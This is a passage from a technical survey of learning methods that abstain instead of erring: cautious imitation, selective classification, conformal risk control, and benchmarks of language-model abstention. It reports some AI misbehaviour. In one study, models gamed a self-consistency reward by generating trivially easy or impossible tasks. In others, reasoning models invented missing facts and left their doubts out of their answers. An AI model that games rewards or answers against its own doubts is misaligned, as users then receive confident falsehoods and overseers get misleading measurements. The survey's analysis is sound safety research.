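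Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, later applied similar caution to imitation. Their learner considers several plausible models of the supervisor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the supervisor to choose. For example, if one model says that the supervisor runs the machine 70% of the time and another says 50%, the learner runs it with probability 50%, stops it with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. If the first model is right, the machine stops with probability 30% plus 20% × 30%, or 36%. In this round, no action is more than 1.2 times as likely as it would be under the supervisor. As the plausible models come to agree, queries become rarer, and events that would be very unlikely under the supervisor remain unlikely under the learner.

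| Learner | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge with a distance check | Supervisor's policy in a known, learnable class; local generalization | Added risk of catastrophe tends to 0 as T grows | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Extension to irreversible decision processes | The same, with local generalization for transitions | Average loss per round tends to 0 as T grows | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
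| Delegative agent | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions; supervisor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Reward approaches the best possible as the horizon grows | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
| Pessimistic agent | True environment and supervisor's policy in countable classes | Eventually matches the supervisor; probably never first to cause a given event | Probability tends to 0 |
| Cautious imitator | Supervisor's policy in a countable class | Events unlikely under the supervisor remain unlikely | Become rarer |

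### Safe eventually or safe throughout

Before he published the pessimistic agent, Cohen questioned whether an agent could be guaranteed safe for its whole lifetime. His post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* imagines an agent that correctly learns what humans value from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive chance that they will write that sequence. The agent therefore can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. It could still be *asymptotically* safe, because over time it would learn how often such errors occur and allow for them. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he asked whether designers could aim for more than asymptotic safety.

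One reply pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, whose regret bound applies to finite horizons. Another suggested a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is nearly optimal by a certain time with high probability. Its writer also objected to the post's title, arguing that the lack of stronger theorems doesn't show that value learning can't satisfy one. A third doubted that the cosmic rays would ever do this in practice, since the universe has a finite lifetime and an agent with more data would need more false evidence to change its mind.

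Cohen's argument rules out a failure probability of exactly zero for a physical machine. But a KWIK guarantee already allows a failure probability of δ, and engineers can add an allowance for hardware faults. A guarantee that holds throughout the run with probability 99.9999% would be much more useful than asymptotic safety, which permits any finite number of disasters before some unknown date. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events gives the stronger kind of guarantee, since it covers the agent's whole lifetime with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like.

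The replies disagreed more about the assumptions behind such theorems. One commenter expected nothing better than asymptotic results in general environments. The defender of delegative learning proposed assuming that the supervisor never strays so far from a good course that returning to it would take too long. Someone objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The defender answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. That may well be true, but an agent needs the guarantee for the reasonable-looking actions that do have such consequences.

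### What the supervisor has to be like

All of these methods move part of the safety problem from the agent to its supervisor. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's risk only relative to the supervisor's. If the supervisor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of surviving a million rounds is about 37%, and an agent with a regret of 0.01 may have only a 36% chance. In 2024 they recommended a supervisor who is almost always safe, and suggested that it may be better to avoid applications where no such person exists.

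Even a competent supervisor occasionally makes mistakes, and the algorithms can lead the agent to repeat them. The delegative agent treats an action as safe if the supervisor might take it. Suppose the supervisor accidentally turns the dial to 450 once in 10,000 rounds. If the agent's hypotheses include this possibility, 450 becomes a permitted setting, and the agent may choose it immediately if it expects that setting to be the most productive. The distance check has a similar weakness, because one wrong answer can justify the same action for every input nearby. In the discussion of Cohen's post, the defender of delegative learning described a version that tolerates a small probability of such errors, and proposed limiting how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the supervisor's, which would prevent the agent from frequently repeating a rare accident.

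These methods require less of the supervisor than approving the agent's plans would. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves. Their agent asks the supervisor to act, so the supervisor only has to behave as usual. This helps less if the agent has already created a situation that the supervisor would never have entered.

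The supervisor must also be consistent, because Plaut and colleagues assume a fixed policy that always gives the same answer to the same input. If the day shift runs the machine at 380 and the night shift shuts it down, no policy in the class fits both, unless the input includes who is on duty. Fatigue causes the same problem, and the number of queries makes it likely. At one minute per query and forty hours a week, 100,000 queries take about 42 weeks, and 720,000 take almost six years.

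Finally, the models assume that the supervisor answers each query in time for the action to take effect in the same round. If a system receives ten inputs a second, a million rounds last about 28 hours. An agent that made 100,000 queries in that time would need an answer every second on average, and each answer would have to arrive within a tenth of a second.

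## Abstention guarantees for a fixed data distribution

If nobody can answer a learner's queries quickly enough, it can do all its learning before it enters service. It receives one batch of labelled examples, then answers or abstains on each new input. An abstention triggers a fallback, such as stopping the machine or passing the case to a specialist. Abstaining no longer gets the learner a label, so it will keep abstaining on the same inputs. The main measure is therefore its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers. If the inputs are i.i.d., some learners can guarantee high coverage as well as zero mistakes.

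Rivest and Sloan (1988) defined such a guarantee in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, twenty years before KWIK. They call a learner *reliable* if the program it produces answers "yes" or "no" only when that answer is correct. A learner whose program always answers "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. PAC learning allows wrong answers on up to a fraction ε of inputs, rather than only abstentions.

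Their example is the rule for who counts as a dependent in American income tax, which combines seven yes-or-no facts about a person. A teacher breaks the rule into seven steps, each joining two earlier items with "and" or "or", and gives labelled examples of one step at a time. For each step, the learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples, and its final program answers only where the remaining candidates agree. When they disagree, the program can identify the step in doubt, so the learner could ask the teacher for more examples of it.

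With seven facts, a learner could memorize all 128 cases. With 100 facts and 100 steps, there are 2^100 possible cases, but the last step has only about 158,000 candidates, few enough for a computer to list. The method depends on a teacher who already knows how to break the rule into steps.

### When the version space agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies what is possible without such a teacher. Its learner answers only if every hypothesis in the version space agrees, which is the same rule that enumeration uses. If the target is in the hypothesis class, the learner is never wrong, whatever the inputs. The i.i.d. assumption matters only for coverage, the probability that the learner answers.

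They prove that no learner guaranteed never to err can have higher coverage than one that answers whenever all surviving rules agree. Suppose a learner answers an input on which two surviving rules disagree. Both rules fit the training examples, so either could be true, and the answer would be wrong under one of them. Balsubramani points out that a learner could still abstain less if it avoided errors only with high probability.

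For a finite hypothesis class and m examples, the probability of abstaining is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1/m)(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs can replace |H| in the formula. For the machine with 1,000 settings, 99% coverage with 95% confidence would then take about 69,600 examples. The PAC bound has ln |H| instead of |H| because a PAC learner needs only one good hypothesis, whereas unanimity requires eliminating every hypothesis that disagrees about common inputs.

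Thresholds need far fewer examples. A direct calculation shows that after about 475 random examples, with 95% confidence, the gap in which the learner still abstains contains at most 1% of the inputs. That is not many more than the 369 a PAC learner needs for an error rate of 1%.

On the exploding panel, the |H| term reflects abstentions the learner actually has to make. Suppose the learner has seen a million random combinations of the 20 switches and none was dangerous. It has then seen about 61% of the possible combinations, and it must abstain on the other 39%, since any of them could be the dangerous one.

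With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, two curved arcs sit back to back, like the brackets in ")(", with a gap between them. The inputs are random points on the arcs, and a straight line through the gap gives the true labels. The hypothesis class contains all straight lines in the plane and has a VC dimension of only 3. After 10,000 examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that any line fitting them has an error rate below 0.7%.

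The zero-mistake learner nevertheless abstains on practically every new point. Each arc bulges towards the other, so a new point on the right-hand arc sticks out slightly beyond the straight line between its nearest sampled neighbours. One line through the gap puts the new point on the right, but another separates just that point from the rest of its arc and puts it on the left. Both lines fit every example, however many there are, so the learner can never rule out either label. Balsubramani attributes this to the poor match between straight lines and curved data.

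Less awkward distributions allow coverage to approach 1. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for linear rules when the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds. For a given confidence level, their bound on the abstention rate shrinks in proportion to (ln m)^(d²)/m, where m is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the logarithm is raised only to the fourth power, so the bound becomes small with a large sample. In ten dimensions the power is 100, and even without its constants the bound stays above 1, which makes it uninformative, until m exceeds 10^280. The true abstention rate may be much lower, but the bound does not guarantee that.

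For linear rules, the learner can check for agreement without listing the version space. It adds the new input to the training set with one label and tests whether some linear rule still fits, then repeats the test with the other label. If both tests succeed, it abstains. This differs from the common practice of abstaining whenever an input lies close to the boundary of one fitted rule. The surviving rules may all agree on an input close to that boundary, and they may disagree on an input well away from it if the input is also far from the training data.

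All this assumes realizability. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) replaced it with a weaker condition on how the errors of different hypotheses are related. In Balsubramani's account, their learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, and answers when they all agree. For thresholds and a million examples, "close" means within about 2.6 percentage points. With high probability, the learner then does as well as the best hypothesis in H on the inputs it answers. But the best hypothesis may itself be wrong on those inputs, just as the best-fitting threshold was wrong about the neglected oil pump.

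### Mapping sentences to meanings

A learner can also check for agreement on outputs much richer than "safe" and "unsafe". *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the unanimity rule to a system that turns questions into formal database queries. In the simplest version, each word contributes a fixed, possibly empty collection of symbols, and a phrase's meaning is the sum of its words' contributions. The training examples pair whole phrases with their meanings, so the learner has to infer what each word contributes.

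Suppose it has seen three phrases:

- "cities in Iowa" means {city, IA}.
- "cities in Ohio" means {city, OH}.
- "area of Iowa" means {area, IA}.

Adding the words of the second and third phrases and subtracting those of the first gives the words in "area of Ohio". The same arithmetic on the meanings gives {area, OH}. Every mapping that fits the examples must give this answer, even if the learner has not determined what each word means. The KWIK agent that subtracted edge costs used the same reasoning.

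To check agreement in general, Khani and colleagues write the word counts of the training phrases as a matrix S and the symbol counts of their meanings as a matrix T. A mapping M fits the data if SM = T. There may be infinitely many such mappings, but two are enough for the test:

1. During training, the learner finds one mapping M₁ well inside the set of mappings that fit.
2. It draws a second mapping, M₂, at random from a small ball around M₁ within that set.
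3. For a new phrase x, it computes xM₁ and xM₂. It answers if they are equal and abstains otherwise.

If the mappings that fit disagree about x, those that give the same answer as M₁ form a slice of the ball with zero volume, like a plane through a sphere. A randomly drawn mapping lands on that slice with probability zero. So if a randomly drawn mapping gives the same answer as M₁, then with probability 1 all the mappings that fit agree about x.

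For speed, this method lets words contribute fractions of a symbol. An even simpler version also allows negative amounts. Both changes enlarge the set of mappings that must agree, so the learner may abstain more often, but never less often. In the example, the simplest version abstains on the single word "Ohio" because it cannot exclude a mapping in which "Ohio" means {city, OH}, "Iowa" means {city, IA}, "cities in" means nothing, and "area of" contributes one area and minus one city. If amounts cannot be negative, the only possible meaning of "Ohio" is {OH}.

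Khani and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They generated a true mapping from 50 words to 20 symbols, with up to two symbols per word, and created 120 training and 50 test inputs of five to ten words each. They divided the words into ten clusters and drew each input's words from a single cluster. All three versions, including an exact one restricted to whole numbers, had 100% precision, meaning every answer they gave was correct. The looser versions had lower recall, the share of correct answers the system recovers, but all of them could reach 100% recall with enough data. With noisy training data from an adversarial distribution, unanimity still gave perfect precision, while methods that fit a single best mapping did not.

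A further test used GeoQuery, a standard collection of geography questions whose sentences violate the assumption that meanings add up. Precision was still 100%, with a recall of 70% for the symbols and 59% for complete queries. This result is encouraging but only empirical, because the theorem's guarantee depends on that assumption.

### Seeing the test inputs in advance

The arcs show how much coverage a learner may have to give up to avoid every error, and coverage bounds also fail if the inputs change after training. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser proposed a model that accepts a few errors but allows the new inputs to come from any distribution. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q. It produces a classifier and a *selector*, which determines whether to accept or reject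 each input. In the definition given by Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, a *PQ learner* must, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfy two conditions:

- The selector rejects at most a share ε of inputs from P.
- For a random input from Q, the probability that the selector accepts it and the classifier is wrong is at most ε.

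Suppose operators trained the learner on dial settings up to 300, and half of the new inputs are above 300. The selector can reject them without breaking the first condition, because they never occur under P. If every new input is above 300, the selector may reject all of them. PQ learning therefore guarantees coverage only for inputs like those in training. Blanchard and colleagues describe PQ learning as the offline counterpart of their model, in which clean and adversarial inputs are mixed.

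A cruder alternative, *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. The learner must accept if Q equals P, and if it accepts, its error rate on Q must be at most ε. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) showed how to build a TDS learner from any PQ learner. The intuition is that a selector rejecting many test inputs is evidence that Q differs from P.

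Klivans and colleagues proved the converse, that a learner that can only accept or reject everything can be turned into one that judges inputs individually. If the TDS learner accepts, the selector can accept every input. If it rejects, it has told a batch of m inputs from Q apart from a batch from P. As the inputs in a P batch are replaced one at a time with inputs from Q, the learner's chance of rejecting rises, so at least one of the m replacements must account for about 1/m of the rise. That replacement yields a test that tells a single input from P apart from one from Q slightly better than chance.

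The construction uses such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again within each region. It stops dividing a region in three cases. If the TDS learner accepts, the region gets that learner's classifier. If nearly all the region's inputs come from Q, the selector rejects them, which barely reduces coverage under P. If nearly all come from P, the region can get any label, because test inputs rarely fall there. The probability of accepting an input and labelling it wrongly is then at most 2ε.

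PQ learning of linear rules is computationally at least as hard as a learning problem that has had no efficient solution for decades. By the equivalence, TDS learning is too, unless designers assume something about P. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner query the labels of points it chooses before it receives the test inputs. It uses these labels to estimate the true rule's weights to within γ/3, and accepts only inputs (scaled to length 1) whose estimated score is at least 2γ/3 away from zero. The true score can differ from the estimate by at most γ/3, so it has the same sign and the label is right. The learner then rescales the remaining training inputs and repeats the process until few are left. As with the dial, someone must be able to label the chosen points safely.

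Unlabelled inputs can also show where several existing classifiers may be wrong. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (Balsubramani, 2016) derives the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed at each abstention rate, given upper limits on the classifiers' error rates and their predictions on the test inputs. For example, suppose two classifiers each err on at most 10% of the inputs and disagree on 20%. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so the disagreements account for all the errors the limits allow, and both classifiers are right on the other 80%. A learner that abstains on the disagreements and otherwise predicts the shared label therefore makes no mistakes.

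However, the limits usually come from a labelled sample. If each classifier's true error rate is 10.5%, both are wrong at once on 0.5% of inputs, or 5,000 in a million.

### Conformal prediction

None of these methods is much use for a model whose hypothesis class is too complicated to analyse. *Conformal prediction* works with any model, including a bad one, because it relies only on how well the model did on examples it was not trained on. For classification, the usual procedure is as follows:

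1. Set aside n labelled *calibration* examples.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct label.
3. Choose the tolerated error rate α, and let q be the calibration score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose a tank classifier has nine calibration scores: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. With α = 20%, q is the eighth score, 0.60. If the model assigns a 70% probability to a new photograph showing a Soviet tank, "Soviet" scores 0.30 and "American" 0.70, so the set contains only "Soviet". If the probabilities are 52% and 48%, both labels stay in the set, and a system that can output only one label would abstain.

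The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. I.i.d. data meet this condition. The new example's true score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It exceeds q only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens at most 20% of the time.

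This probability is an average over all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. With α = 10%, suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain both labels and so cannot be wrong. The guarantee would still hold if 100 of the other 200 sets were wrong, which is half of the answers the system gives.

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other measures of error, and can limit wrong answers directly. It suits language models, whose possible answers are too numerous to list. A designer can use a confidence score instead, for example how often the model gives an equivalent answer when it receives the same question ten times. The system answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers, so the designer picks the lowest threshold at which

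(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where W is the number of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that it also gets the new question wrong. With 999 graded questions and α = 5%, W can be at most 49. The expected share of new questions that receive a wrong answer is then at most 5%. If the system answers only 500 of the calibration questions at that threshold, 49 wrong answers are almost 10% of the answers it gives. "Wrong" also means whatever the graders marked as wrong, so errors they missed do not count.

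Setting α to zero would make the system abstain on everything under either method, because the conformal set would have to include every label and no threshold would satisfy the formula for risk control. For α = one in a million, the designer would need at least 999,999 graded questions and a threshold at which the system answered none of them wrongly. This is much like testing a finished system, and very low failure rates are just as hard to demonstrate.

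With a fixed α above zero, mistakes keep accumulating, and they can all fall on one kind of question. Khani and colleagues use "How many painkillers should I take?" as an example of a question where a system should admit ignorance instead of guessing. Suppose 1% of the calibration questions concern doses, and the model answers all of them confidently and wrongly. These mistakes fit within a limit of 5%. If the system then becomes popular with patients and dose questions rise to 20% of the total, it will answer at least 20% of all questions wrongly, even though the designers followed every step correctly.

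## Why deep networks do not meet the conditions

Conformal prediction treats a deep network as a black box, so it can only limit an average error rate. A KWIK guarantee depends on what happens inside the network.

A deep network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. The table below compares such a network with enumeration, which satisfies the KWIK guarantee on the dial.

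| What a KWIK learner needs | Enumeration on the dial | A deep network |
|---|---|---|
| To tell whether all consistent hypotheses agree | Compares up to 1,000 rules | Training returns one set of weights and no information about the others that fit |
| A class with a low KWIK bound | At most 999 abstentions | For a billion 16-bit weights, \|H\| − 1 has about 4.8 billion digits |
| The true rule in the class | Holds if the danger has a single threshold | Plausible for a very large network, but unproven for the networks that training finds |
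| An exact update after each label | Deletes every rule the label contradicts | Shifts many weights at once, which can spoil earlier answers |

A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16 billion) different functions, so |H| is at most 2^(16 billion). The halving algorithm would make at most 16 billion mistakes, and the PAC formula gives a sample size of about 1.1 trillion for an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. These numbers are small enough to imagine because they depend on the logarithm of |H|, but enumeration's bound grows with |H| itself. If the weights can be any real numbers, even one artificial neuron can represent every threshold on a continuous dial, so no finite bound on mistakes or abstentions exists.

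Training a network on a new example can make it wrong on an old one. For example, suppose a model multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results. The true weights are 1 and 1, and the model starts with 0 and 0. The first example has features [1, 0] and label 1, so a training step changes the weights to 1 and 0, which fits it exactly. The second example has features [1, 1] and label 2. The smallest change that fits it gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and the model now predicts 1.5 for the first example instead of 1. This never happens with a version space, because deleted hypotheses do not come back. Engineers can retrain on all the old examples after every label, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network.

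### Some network fits every answer

Even with perfect updates, a more basic problem would remain, because a flexible enough class of networks makes the learner abstain on every new input. Suppose the class can fit any labelling of any 1,001 inputs, and the learner has seen labels for 1,000. For any new input, however ordinary it looks, some network fits all 1,000 labels and labels the new input "safe", while another fits them and labels it "unsafe". Both networks are in the version space, so the unanimity rule has to abstain.

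If both networks have a single hidden layer, the second is easy to build from the first. Three extra units are enough to add a narrow spike that changes the output at the new input and is zero at all the old ones. On a continuous dial, for example, the spike can make a network label 299.5 unsafe while it still labels 299 and 300 safe. With photographs, one first picks a direction in the space of images along which the new photograph has a different position from every old one, then builds the spike along that direction.

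Enumeration is then no better than memorization, which is useless for photographs because they almost never recur exactly. A better rule for abstaining would not help, because El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that a learner guaranteed never to err cannot answer more often than one that uses the unanimity rule.

Restricting the hypothesis class to networks that training finds from random starting weights would exclude most of the spikes, because training rarely produces them, but it would not meet KWIK's conditions. The remaining networks may agree on most new inputs, and the learner could then answer those inputs. But nobody can list the networks in this smaller class or prove that the true rule is one of them. The class would also depend on the labels, because they affect which networks training finds, and a KWIK learner's hypothesis class must be fixed before the first input.

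Sometimes the true rule has an isolated exception. On the exploding panel, one combination of switches out of a million is dangerous. A learner using a smaller class without isolated exceptions would label that combination safe. The smaller class would also fail in the tank parable if training found only networks that respond to brightness.

### What uncertainty estimates measure

Engineers have several practical ways to make a network abstain. The simplest is to have it abstain when it assigns a low probability to its own answer. But that probability can be very high where the model has no relevant data. A single-threshold model of the dial, for example, assigns its highest probabilities to its answers at the lowest settings, where the neglected oil pump wrecks the machine.

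An *ensemble* is closer to a version space. Engineers train several networks from different random weights and abstain when the networks disagree, so the method estimates how much the results of training vary. Suppose 5% of training runs would learn to recognise tanks and the rest would learn brightness. An ensemble of ten networks then has only a 40% chance of including one that recognises tanks, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 networks. If no training run learns to recognise tanks, the networks will agree on the wrong answer however many there are.

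*Dropout* imitates an ensemble with a single network. Engineers run the same input several times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measure how much the answers vary. The variation shows how heavily the answer depends on particular units. They choose what share of the units to switch off, so the variation need not shrink as the network sees more data. It can also be small when the answer is wrong, since the network may still respond to brightness in most of the runs.

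Other methods estimate how unfamiliar an input is by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of the training examples, and abstain if none is close. But a network that has learned to classify tanks by brightness may represent a Soviet tank under cloud almost exactly like an American one. The method then finds a close match and lets the network answer.

Developers can also train a language model to say "I don't know" by rewarding it for that response on questions where they want it. The model learns to predict which questions resemble those, and this prediction can be wrong in the same ways as its other answers. Conformal risk control can use any of these estimates as its confidence score, but that does not make the score itself reliable.

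### Mistakes from the first example

Arnold's *Guess-and-Learn (G&L)* (2025) measures how many mistakes networks make while learning a task. The learner receives a pool of unlabelled items. It picks one, predicts the label, sees the right answer and updates, either immediately or after a batch. Unlike a KWIK learner, it cannot abstain, so it must guess when it is uncertain, and its wrong guesses count as mistakes.

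One pool came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Random guessing would produce about 270 mistakes in the first 300 digits. ViT-B/16, a large image network already trained on other pictures, made 136 on average in its best configuration. It updated only after every 50 labels, and random guessing on the first 50 digits would account for about 45 of those mistakes. A much older method, which classifies each digit by a vote among the labels of the seven most similar examples, made roughly 80 to 100.

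Arnold estimates that an ideal learner would make 7 to 12 mistakes over the whole pool. It would first sort the digits into ten groups without labels, then guess which digit each group represents, ruling out names as it goes. This leads to 10 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 7.1, mistakes on average, plus a few for digits that are hard to read. The estimate is a rough reference point, not a bound. If the groups were perfect, a KWIK learner could abstain nine times, deduce the tenth name and make no mistakes, but it could guarantee this only if it knew the groups were perfect.

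The experiments covered only two datasets. On the other, a collection of news texts, pretraining helped a lot, but the language model BERT still made about 80 to 130 mistakes on the first 300 texts with its best training method.

### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models abstain when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have false premises, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram that omits the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting necessary context from ordinary mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

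Models' rate of abstention on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly 100% in one dataset to nearly zero in a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights abstained at almost the same rate. Two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even though the training improved their accuracy on answerable problems. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented it. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its rate of abstention stayed the same or fell.

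These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The side effect of training is more important, because it shows that accuracy and abstention can move in opposite directions. The reasoning models also often wrote down their doubts but left them out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the models' internal states carry information about whether a problem is solvable, but that their answers do not reflect it. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

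In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) cite earlier research in which leading models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. They tried to improve the self-assessment of two small models without outside labels. Each model invented some tasks that it should be able to do and some that it should not, and judged each task eight times as feasible or infeasible. Its reward was the share of those judgments that matched the majority.

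After 30 rounds, one model's score for consistent judgments had risen from 33.6% to 43.0%, and the other's from 39.2% to 48.3%. The paper reports the first gain as 28%, which is the relative improvement; the absolute gain is 9.4 percentage points. On 1,000 questions from an outside dataset, half of them unanswerable, the first model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 56.1 to 63.1, and the second's from 62.2 to 68.3.

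The reward measures only whether the model's judgments agree, so a model that judges an impossible task feasible eight times out of eight gets the full reward. Kale and Dhami also noticed that the models began to produce trivially easy or hopelessly hard tasks, on which their judgments agreed more readily, and added filters to remove these tasks. In enumeration, agreement among the remaining hypotheses is trustworthy because realizability guarantees that one of them is correct, but there is no comparable guarantee for eight judgments from the same network.

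### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models abstain much better than those in AbstentionBench, at least on questions of fact. *AA-Omniscience*, by the company Artificial Analysis, describes a benchmark that tests this, originally with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention counts as zero, according to the company's 2025 announcement. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Soon after the launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

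High accuracy did not always come with fewer mistakes. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, answering 57% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* also reported that it had more knowledge than its competitors but abstained less often.

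Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results from the start of November 2026, after the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% right. Its net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer only 11% of the time and otherwise abstained or gave a partial answer. These figures imply that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on 4% to 5%, so Claude Fable 5.1 gave nearly five times as many wrong answers.

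Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon did not get right, it answered 4% wrongly, which was the lowest rate. It was not among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of all the questions correctly. That means it was wrong on at least about 2% of them, or about 20,000 in a million questions of this difficulty. A model can also have a low rate because it rarely answers. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

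The ranking is already out of date. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagships that came out later in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Updates can also make a model less accurate. At the end of October, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the August model. The article cites an addendum to OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart, but its tables show that the model's score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

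### Grading that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons that language models produce false statements instead of answering "I don't know". The first is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. The second is how developers grade the model afterwards.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that, for a pretrained model, generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The paper turns the language model into a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a sufficiently high probability, and tests it on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of this mixture, the model's rate of generating errors is at least 20% minus two correction terms. The first term is small when plausible errors far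 outnumber valid answers. The second is small when the model is *calibrated*, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text.

Birthdays are a difficult case because they follow no pattern. Suppose a billion training examples state such facts, and 20% of the examples give a fact that appears only once. The theorem implies that, with 99% probability, a calibrated model will be wrong at least 19% of the time, even if the training text contains no errors.

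Kalai and colleagues stress that some kinds of systems can avoid errors. A program with a table of known answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. In KWIK terms, this is memorization with one reliable rule added. But the program would be a poor model of ordinary text, and pretraining rewards good models of text.

After pretraining, developers could teach the model to abstain, but most tests favor guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

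They propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 90%, the penalty is 9 points. The benchmark from Artificial Analysis deducts one point, which corresponds to t = 50%, so a model gains by answering even when it has a 49% chance of being wrong. For a system that may be wrong only once in a million answers, the penalty would have to be 999,999 points. A single mistake would then outweigh any possible score on a test of 6,000 questions, and a perfect score would be weak evidence that the model met the target.

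This is a convincing account of why a model might answer despite internal signs of doubt. It is based on the incentives that grading creates rather than on an experiment that changed the grading, but Kirichenko and colleagues' results offer some support. In one family of models whose developers had published every stage of training, the models abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Better grading would still not produce a KWIK learner, because a penalty for wrong answers teaches a model to abstain only when its confidence is low. A model that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks may be wrong with high confidence.

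### Can anyone predict the number of mistakes?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply mistake bounds directly to language models. They treat each possible response to a dangerous request as a hypothesis and each *token* (a word or part of a word) as an input. The model makes a mistake whenever its token departs from the safest response. The lowest possible mistake bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

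In 2017, Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class. Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make on dangerous requests. They think this may help safety, because attackers face the same obstacle as long as the safe responses stay secret.

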